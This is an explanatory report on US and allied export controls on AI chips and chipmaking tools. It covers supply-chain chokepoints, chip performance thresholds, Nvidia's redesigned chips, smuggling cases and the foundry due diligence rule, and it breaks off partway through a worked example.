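# How Far Up the Semiconductor Supply Chain AI Hardware Controls Should Reach

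## The AI chip supply chain and the laws that reach into it

Export controls on AI hardware require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods to certain buyers or countries. The goods may be AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, or the machines and materials used to make chips. The United States has the most far-reaching controls and has been tightening them against China since 2018. Its stated aim is to limit China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips, because it worries that China will use commercial chips and AI for military purposes. The Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the most important makers of chipmaking machines, have added controls of their own.

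A government writing such rules must choose where along the supply chain to apply them. It could license only the finished chip, or extend the rules to the factory, the machines in the factory, or the lasers, lenses and pumps in those machines. Much depends on how many firms work at each step.

### Backwards from the data centre

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the data centres of a few cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

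Those companies get their chips from chip designers, which work out a chip's circuits and pay other firms to make it. A designer needs engineers and a lot of money, but not a factory. Nvidia is by far the largest. Its chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also tracks AMD and China's Huawei, and these five designers together account for the large majority of the world's capacity. More companies are starting to design AI chips, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that every major cloud company now does.

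To design an advanced chip, which has billions of transistors, engineers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what the chip should do into a layout that a factory can produce. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the EDA market. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the British firm Arm's share of the market for one common type of block at 41%.

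The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC dominates this stage, with 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%. Those shares cover old and new generations of chip technology. Chipmakers call these generations nodes and name them in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's share at the newest nodes is about 90%. Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete in AI chips, but all of them rely on TSMC to make them.

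AI processors need a fast supply of data, so most leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three firms dominated the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 10% of the wider market for working memory (DRAM) but does not appear in the HBM ranking. HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

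Packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS that mounts both on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. A limit on HBM or advanced packaging would therefore affect AI almost exclusively, while a limit on advanced processor manufacturing would also affect phones, PCs and networking equipment.

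Chipmaking tools account for 70–80% of the cost of building and equipping an advanced chip factory, or fab. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, etching tools carve the patterns, deposition tools add films as little as one atom thick, ion implanters alter the silicon's electrical properties, and inspection tools look for faults. Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These figures come from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee by a former White House and State Department official who wants tighter controls on tools. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of the Chinese market.

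ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the newest nodes require. Only Dutch and Japanese firms make machines for the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which shines light through a layer of water.

The supply chain widens upstream of the toolmakers. McGuire says one EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's total number of suppliers at 5,100. But every EUV machine depends on a few of these suppliers. Khan names two German firms, Carl Zeiss for the mirrors and TRUMPF for the lasers, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer for light sources. A control on parts could therefore mean monitoring three or four companies or several thousand, depending on which parts the government wants to control.

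Fabs also use up materials. Large silicon wafers come from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Photomasks are plates that carry the pattern of a particular chip, and photoresists are light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafer. Both come mostly from Japan, the United States and South Korea, and Taiwan also supplies photomasks. China leads in raw minerals. When Khan wrote, it dominated gallium production and processed virtually all of the world's mined rare earths.

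### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Its basic instrument is the Commerce Control List, which describes dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) by their technical features. The regulations specify which destinations require a licence. A control is country-wide when a product needs a licence for every buyer in a country. Sellers can check the list to see whether a product is controlled, but because the list depends on technical thresholds, firms can find ways to stay below them. CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to fall below limits that BIS set in October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

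The Entity List names foreign organisations and people whose activities BIS considers contrary, or potentially contrary, to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send them listed dual-use goods and other items. The list's weakness is that an unlisted subsidiary or spin-off can keep buying. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed partnerships with American firms.

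BIS keeps two other lists of buyers. Companies on the Military End-User List need licences for specified goods because of the risk that the technology will reach a military. The validated end-user programme lets approved facilities receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment.

End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. One bars American toolmakers from supplying even ordinary machines to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The seller must assess what its customer does at the fab, and its liability depends on what it knew. A related rule, which covers people rather than goods, bars US citizens and companies, among others, from servicing equipment at such fabs. McGuire reports that American firms stopped both on-site and remote maintenance there.

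These controls would be easy to avoid if US law stopped at the US border, but two rules extend it further. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods when controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. Suppose a German firm sells a Chinese buyer a $1 million machine containing $200,000 worth of American parts that would themselves need a licence for China. The controlled share is 20%, so the rule does not apply if the threshold is 25%. If those parts are worth $300,000, the share is 30%, and US rules treat the machine much as if it had been exported from the US. If the threshold is 0%, a single controlled part worth $50 brings the machine under the rule.

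When Khan wrote in 2021, both thresholds applied to chips going to China. The threshold was 0% for most controlled chips and 25% for controlled memory chips and uncontrolled chips. Only physical content counted, so using an American design did not add American content to a foreign-made chip. Khan regarded this as a loophole.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 BIS wrote a version of it for Huawei, which required any foundry anywhere to get a licence before using American tools or software to make chips for the company. TSMC complied. Khan's explanation is that no advanced fab could operate without American tools for the foreseeable future, which gave the US government leverage over factories where it had no other authority.

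Finally, the policy for deciding licence applications can matter more than the length of any list. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application, and Khan found that in practice they had typically approved licences for chipmaking tools and related technology, so the controls had little effect. Customers who feared a delay or a refusal still had reason to buy from non-American suppliers, so a control with lenient licensing can cost American firms sales without denying China very much.

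### Three choices in one line

A government designing AI hardware controls has to decide which layer of the supply chain to control, which products and buyers to cover at that layer, and how far its rules should extend into other countries.

McGuire argues that controls should focus on chipmaking tools, because limits on selling AI chips to China work only as long as China cannot make such chips itself. Khan reached a similar position by considering the cost to American industry. Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips from the United States and its allies, and broad limits on finished chips could do the American industry irreparable harm. Khan expected toolmakers to suffer much less, because the world would still need about as many chips as before. Fabs elsewhere would make the ones that China could not, and after roughly two lean years the toolmakers would be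 selling their machines to those fabs instead. This argument depends on new fabs being built elsewhere and on China failing to build good tools of its own.

The breadth of a control depends partly on its technical threshold, and small changes in the threshold have large effects. Khan projected that in 2021 Chinese fabs would spend $1.1 billion on tools for nodes of 16 nm and below, $7.5 billion for 28 nm and below, and $9.6 billion for 45 nm and below. Moving the limit from 16 to 28 nm would therefore have covered almost seven times as much spending. A limit at 5 nm would have covered none, because China had no fabs that advanced. Khan judged 28 or 16 nm the most sustainable thresholds; at 45 nm, China already had so much capacity that new controls would do little to limit its supply of such chips.

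Rules also vary in which buyers they cover, from a few named companies to every fab that does a certain kind of work to the whole country. McGuire prefers country-wide rules because they are simpler to run and leave less room for a permitted buyer to pass goods to a forbidden one. But they also stop sales to customers who pose no particular danger. To address part of that problem, Khan proposed exempting Chinese fabs owned by American and allied companies, provided they obeyed the controls on chips.

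When one government restricts exports alone, buyers can turn to suppliers in other countries. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American chip firms lost sales and Huawei began to switch to non-American suppliers. The 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule then closed off chips from foreign fabs as well. Khan cites satellites as an earlier warning. When the United States restricted its own satellite exports, foreign producers began to serve the customers American firms could not.

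The alternative is to persuade other governments to adopt the same controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export controls on dual-use goods, had 42 members at the time, including Russia, and Khan expected agreement there to be slow. The brief proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries. Because extraterritorial rules impose on allies and are hard to enforce, it treated them as a tool for major risks when cooperation fails and as leverage in negotiations. The United States has since wavered between the two approaches. A December 2024 rule covered foreign-made tools with any American content but exempted those from 33 allied countries.

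The number of governments that must agree depends on which layer of the supply chain a control targets and how broad the control is. The Netherlands is enough for EUV machines, while immersion DUV machines require both the Netherlands and Japan. For advanced chemical vapour deposition, one way of laying down films, Khan's minimum group was the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

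### CSET's options and its test for a chokepoint

Khan's brief, published in January 2021 before most of today's controls existed, was an early attempt to set out the full range of options systematically. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a companion study by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), described the layers in more detail. The brief's central term is "chokepoint", which Khan used for an input that advanced chip production requires and that, for the time being, only the United States and its allies can supply.

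Khan gave four signs of a durable chokepoint. The item is tangible and hard to steal or copy. It is expensive. Making it takes skilled people with know-how that nobody has fully written down. Few suppliers make it, preferably because high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out.

An EUV machine meets all four conditions. Design software meets the first one poorly, because users can pirate it and controls cannot recall copies already installed on Chinese computers. Many tool parts may not meet the last condition. McGuire notes that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subsystems from several vendors.

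Khan then listed the inputs that governments could withhold from Chinese fabs.

| Option | What governments would withhold | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: lithography only | EUV and immersion DUV machines, with key inputs to EUV machines | Netherlands and Japan; United States and Germany for the inputs |
| 1B: other tool chokepoints | Atomic layer etching, advanced ion implanters, inspection tools | United States and Japan, plus others depending on the tool |
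| 1C: all tool chokepoints | Everything in 1A and 1B | United States, Netherlands, Japan and others as needed |
| 2: materials | Photomasks, photoresists and the machines that make masks | United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; Germany and Sweden for mask-making machines |
| 3: design software | EDA support for Chinese fabs' advanced nodes | United States |

The advantage of controlling only lithography is that officials can target a specific node threshold, because particular machines go with particular nodes. A fab that cannot get the lithography machine also has no reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. The risks are that the Dutch government might refuse to take part, or that China might put billions of dollars a year into lithography, the one thing it lacked, and import the rest. Khan thought a commercial Chinese EUV machine was at least a decade away but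 acknowledged that it could come sooner.

Option 1B was a weaker fallback in case the Dutch refused. Some of these other tools serve many nodes, which makes thresholds hard to write, and Chinese toolmakers had their best prospects in these products. Controlling all the tool chokepoints together would mean more licensing work, but China would have to replace everything at once. Including American tools would also give Washington a better case to put to the Dutch and the Japanese. The United States makes no EUV or immersion DUV machines, so under a lithography-only control, the Dutch and the Japanese would give up sales while American toolmakers faced no direct restrictions.

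A fab can run for years on machines it already owns, but it needs a constant supply of materials such as photoresist. A control on photoresists would therefore hurt existing fabs faster than a control on tools would. Khan could point to a recent precedent. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea, which put Samsung's fabs at risk.

Design software looked politically simplest to control because American firms had 96% of the market. The software needs a file from the foundry, called a process design kit, that models the foundry's manufacturing process at a given node. Khan wanted to stop American software firms from receiving these files from advanced Chinese fabs. Without software to design chips for them, the fabs would be unusable. But export controls govern what leaves a country, and these files enter the United States from China, so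 Khan conceded that other laws might be necessary.

Khan also set out options covering Chinese chip designers, finished chips and cloud computing, but argued that governments should first restrict what fabs need. If that failed or proved politically impossible, they could restrict Chinese chip designers' access to design software and circuit designs. Khan wanted finished chips to stay broadly available for civilian use, but said governments should refuse licences to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and firms working with the military.

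The scheme barely covers parts for chipmaking tools. Khan named light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers for EUV machines, and suggested in a note that the United States or Germany could use such components to block re-exports of the machines if the Dutch would not act. None of the five options would have covered foreign pumps or valves that a Chinese toolmaker wanted for an etching machine.

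## Controlling only finished AI chips: the limits on Nvidia since 2022

Khan's 2021 brief would have kept most finished chips on sale to civilian buyers in China. The US government was stricter. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to send China the A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, or its successor, the H100. On 7 October BIS issued a rule covering all chips above certain technical thresholds. The same package restricted chipmaking tools, so nobody has observed the effect of limits on finished chips alone. BIS has since rewritten the chip rules several times.

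### The 2022 thresholds and the first redesigns

Under the October 2022 rule, companies needed a licence to export a chip to China if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for its connections to other chips. The processing score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on.

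Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s, so it only just reached both limits. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange results.

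The 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached both its processing and connection-speed limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same slow connections but the H100's full processing score, more than three times the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had designed around the slower connections.

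### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and adopted two measures of the processor itself:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the computation in an AI model. The formula doubles the figure because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a datasheet's figure already counts both, TPP is that figure, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the processor silicon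 made with the kind of transistor used at nodes of about 16 nm and below.

For chips designed or sold for data centres, BIS set two tiers:

| Tier | A chip falls in it if | Consequence for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | It is below the upper tier, and TPP is at least 2,400 with density of at least 1.6, or TPP is at least 1,600 with density of at least 3.2 | Seller could ship after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected |

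The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H800 has the same processor and scores, so the new rule ended its sale to China. The A800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, also fell in the upper tier. Nvidia released a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 for Chinese customers.

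Nvidia's next data centre chip for China was the H20. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and on the same 814 mm² die its density is about 2.9. The chip falls just outside the lower tier, which would have covered it at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. At the H20's TPP, any die smaller than 740 mm² would have been too dense. Nvidia therefore had to use almost as much advanced silicon as in an H100 to deliver 15% of the H100's processing power.

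The density measure also guards against a company selling a powerful chip as several weak ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979, but its density would still be 19.4, which would keep it in the upper tier. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten to get each piece below a TPP of 1,600, and its customers would then have to wire together ten times as many chips.

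Neither measure covers memory, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connections (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

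When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text. Memory speed, more than processing speed, often limits how fast the answer comes. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, which has become a large part of what AI companies do.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed the policy three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

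In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has the H100's processor and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to review exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s case by case, instead of presuming denial. The H200 is under both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell data centre chips, such as the B200, are over them. Applicants also had to show that American buyers would not go short, limit sales to China to half of their American sales, and have the chips tested in an American laboratory. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the administration collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China. The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in approving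 sales that it had previously treated as a security risk.

Few H200s went to China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information reported that Kessler had pushed staff to approve the exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections (summarised in Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026), so American reluctance does not seem to explain the low numbers. China was also rationing the chips. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of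 these had to stay outside mainland China.

Some members of Congress tried to take part of the decision away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, proposed letting Congress block sales of advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, dealt instead with chips after export and would have required a way to verify their location.

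### Smuggling and the November 2026 rule

Chips can reach China without a licence if someone buys them legally elsewhere and sends them on. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers worth some $2.5 billion to China. One signed a plea agreement in September, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case on 8 December, alleging that the executive worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If the allegations are true, this case probably involved far more computing power than the licensed H200 trade had by July.

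The Justice Department confirmed in November that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, as Stanciuc (2026) related in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Those imports do not prove that the chips went on to China, but they suggest that a chip designer cannot cut off a buyer just by refusing to deal with it. Chinese universities that the US government had blacklisted have also bought Nvidia chips, as Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

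Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long dismissed reports of large-scale smuggling. He resigned in November amid reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after Trump called for his return. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). On 1 December, Huang told two House committees in a closed interview that he now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee (AFP, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). In his prepared statement, Huang had said that Nvidia complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted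 chips.

The interview showed how much the control depends on what sellers know about their customers. Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority. BIS can put a company on the Entity List or send sellers an "is informed" letter, which tells them that they need a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia's defenders can cite the company's statement that BIS did neither for Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that members of both parties now want to know whether officials passed on their suspicions, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

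The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules during the controversy. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one without smuggling, by renting it over the internet from a data centre abroad. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to get a licence. BIS made an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

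The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the government had never enforced.

### Should controls stop at the chip?

Supporters of controlling only finished chips can point out that four of the five main designers are American, so Washington can regulate them directly, without asking the Netherlands or Japan for anything. An official can also work out in a minute, from a chip's datasheet and die area, whether it needs a licence, whereas an end-use rule for chipmaking tools requires knowledge of the buyer's fab. The government can adjust chip controls quickly, too. It closed the H800 gap within a year and stopped H20 exports with a letter. And because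 chips improve fast, a fixed threshold soon becomes stricter relative to the best chip available.

Officials can tighten chip controls quickly by letter, but they can loosen them just as easily. Between April 2025 and January 2026, US policy went from blocking the H20 to considering licences for a chip several times more powerful. China keeps whatever it buys while the rules are loose. Tools installed in a fab are also hard to take back, but policy changes every few months help chip buyers more, because chips can be delivered in weeks while a fab takes years to build.

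Nvidia's ability to redesign chips to fit the limits is a less serious objection than it was in 2022. The A800 and H800 lost little performance that mattered, while the H20 had 85% less processing power than the H100. BIS had improved its measure of performance by then, although it missed memory bandwidth until 2025. But each revision came after Nvidia had sold chips that the government later decided to restrict.

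Resale is harder to fix with a better formula. There may be only a few designers, but their chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries, any of which could divert them. The November 2026 rule therefore puts duties on overseas data centres and chip exporters as well as on designers. A control that begins with a handful of firms can thus spread downstream to a large part of the cloud industry, rather than upstream to the makers of chipmaking tools.

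The most basic limitation, which McGuire stresses, is that none of these rules stops China from making its own chips. Huawei can design a chip with any TPP, and licensing Nvidia's exports does not affect whether a foundry will make it. Separate rules cover foundries abroad that might make chips for Huawei, and others cover the imported machines Chinese fabs rely on. Without the foundry and machine rules, limits on Nvidia would give Chinese designers a protected home market and leave them free to supply it.

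### The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips

That prospect leads some people to argue for selling more. Huang has long made this case, and Lutnick used it in July 2025 to defend the return of the H20. Developers write AI software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Huawei will have fewer customers, less revenue for research and fewer outside programmers finding faults in its software. Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on better chips, and the United States keeps the option of cutting off supplies later. On this view, the best chip to sell is one good enough to beat Huawei's but well behind what American companies can buy.

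Opponents reply that an exported chip displaces a Chinese one only if Chinese manufacturers have chips they cannot sell. If their fabs are already producing all they can, China uses both domestic and imported chips, and its total computing power rises. Opponents also doubt that China would stay dependent on imported chips, because Beijing wanted a self-sufficient chip industry well before 2022 and can reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington allows.

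The H200 is the best test so far, and its results favour opponents of sales. When the chip was legally available, Beijing admitted a limited number and had most of the licensed allowance stay abroad, where Chinese companies could use the chips without taking sales from domestic chipmakers. James reported that Chinese chips were by then taking over the home market. Supporters of sales can answer that the offer came too late, because Chinese companies had learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on Nvidia. They may be right about the companies, which had bought Nvidia's chips eagerly for years, but it is harder to believe that the Chinese government would have accepted lasting dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off with a letter.

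## Making foundries check their customers: TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip does not need Nvidia, but it still needs a foundry. Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in mid-2019, at 7 nm. Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm AI chip until the A100 in 2020. Chinese government agencies were then under orders to replace foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply them when the US rules of 2020 cut it off from TSMC.

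Those rules did little to help TSMC recognise a Huawei chip that arrived under another company's name.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. TechSpot, citing two people who spoke to Reuters, reports that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

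The companies deny wrongdoing. TSMC says it has delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, and Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the Huawei investigation. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. But TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the next model, the 910C, as Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports. The teardowns are strong evidence that Huawei obtained TSMC dies. The claim that it got them through Sophgo is based on the matching design and anonymous sources.

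TSMC made nearly 3 million dies of this design, according to an outside estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank. Reuters reported the figure, and TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* repeats it. The possible fine allows a rough check. US law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, and Reuters's sources spoke of $1 billion or more, which implies sales of at least $500 million. The die measures about 665 mm² in teardowns, so around 80 fit on a standard wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer and three-quarters of the dies worked, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers and 3 million good dies. The price and yield are assumptions, but they are plausible for a mature 7 nm process.

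The 910C combines two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for 1.5 million processors. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025. Most used stockpiled TSMC-made dies, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calls this stockpile a "die bank", and its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* judges that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. If Sophgo was the main route, a single customer's orders undid much of what the 2020 rules had achieved.

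Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a foundry cannot tell from a design who first developed it or who will use it, but argues that this order should have raised alarms at TSMC. The die had tens of billions of transistors, which makes a design hard and expensive to develop, and the customer was a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. Such signs matter legally because the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule depends on what the seller knew or had reason to know.

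In April 2025, The Japan Times (2025) carried the Reuters report that TSMC might face a $1 billion penalty. By early December 2026, the Commerce Department had announced neither a penalty nor a settlement. The department had acted faster against TSMC's customers. In November 2024 it reportedly sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping AI processors of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. TSMC also became more careful, dropping PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, in early 2025 after an internal investigation.

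### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS had already tried to help foundries spot disguised AI chips. In October 2023 it published a warning that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was very likely to need a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that came across such a product had to investigate, and if doubts remained, it was supposed to consult BIS or apply for a licence.

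The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this failed. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could forbid the foundry from examining the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even with the file. BIS concluded that controls would work better if they relied on facts manufacturers can verify. A foundry knows which node it is using and can establish the transistor count with the packager's help.

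The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 therefore starts from a presumption. It covers logic chips, meaning processors as opposed to memory, made at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or with the kind of transistor typical of those nodes. A foundry or packager must treat each one as a data centre AI chip in the upper performance tier, and so get a licence wherever such a chip needs one, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

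| Basis for overcoming the presumption | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS and other agencies have vetted the company and put it on a public list |
| Authorised designer | The company has its headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country, has no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agrees to supply information for reports to BIS |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside China and other embargoed countries and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
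| Packaging by an approved packager | A packager on BIS's list confirms the same count |

For packages without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This lets designers of ordinary processors add transistors over time while keeping the stricter limit for chips with HBM, the memory that AI needs. BIS's first list of approved designers had about 30 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.

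The rule uses packagers as checkpoints because a foundry that ships unpackaged wafers does not see whether the customer later has two dies joined together or HBM added, while the packager does.

Suppose a company in Shanghai that is on no US list asks TSMC to make a 7 nm driver-assistance processor for cars. Under the January 2025 rule, the order would have gone as follows:

1. The node is below 16 nm, so TSMC must presume that the processor is a data centre AI chip, which would need a licence for China.
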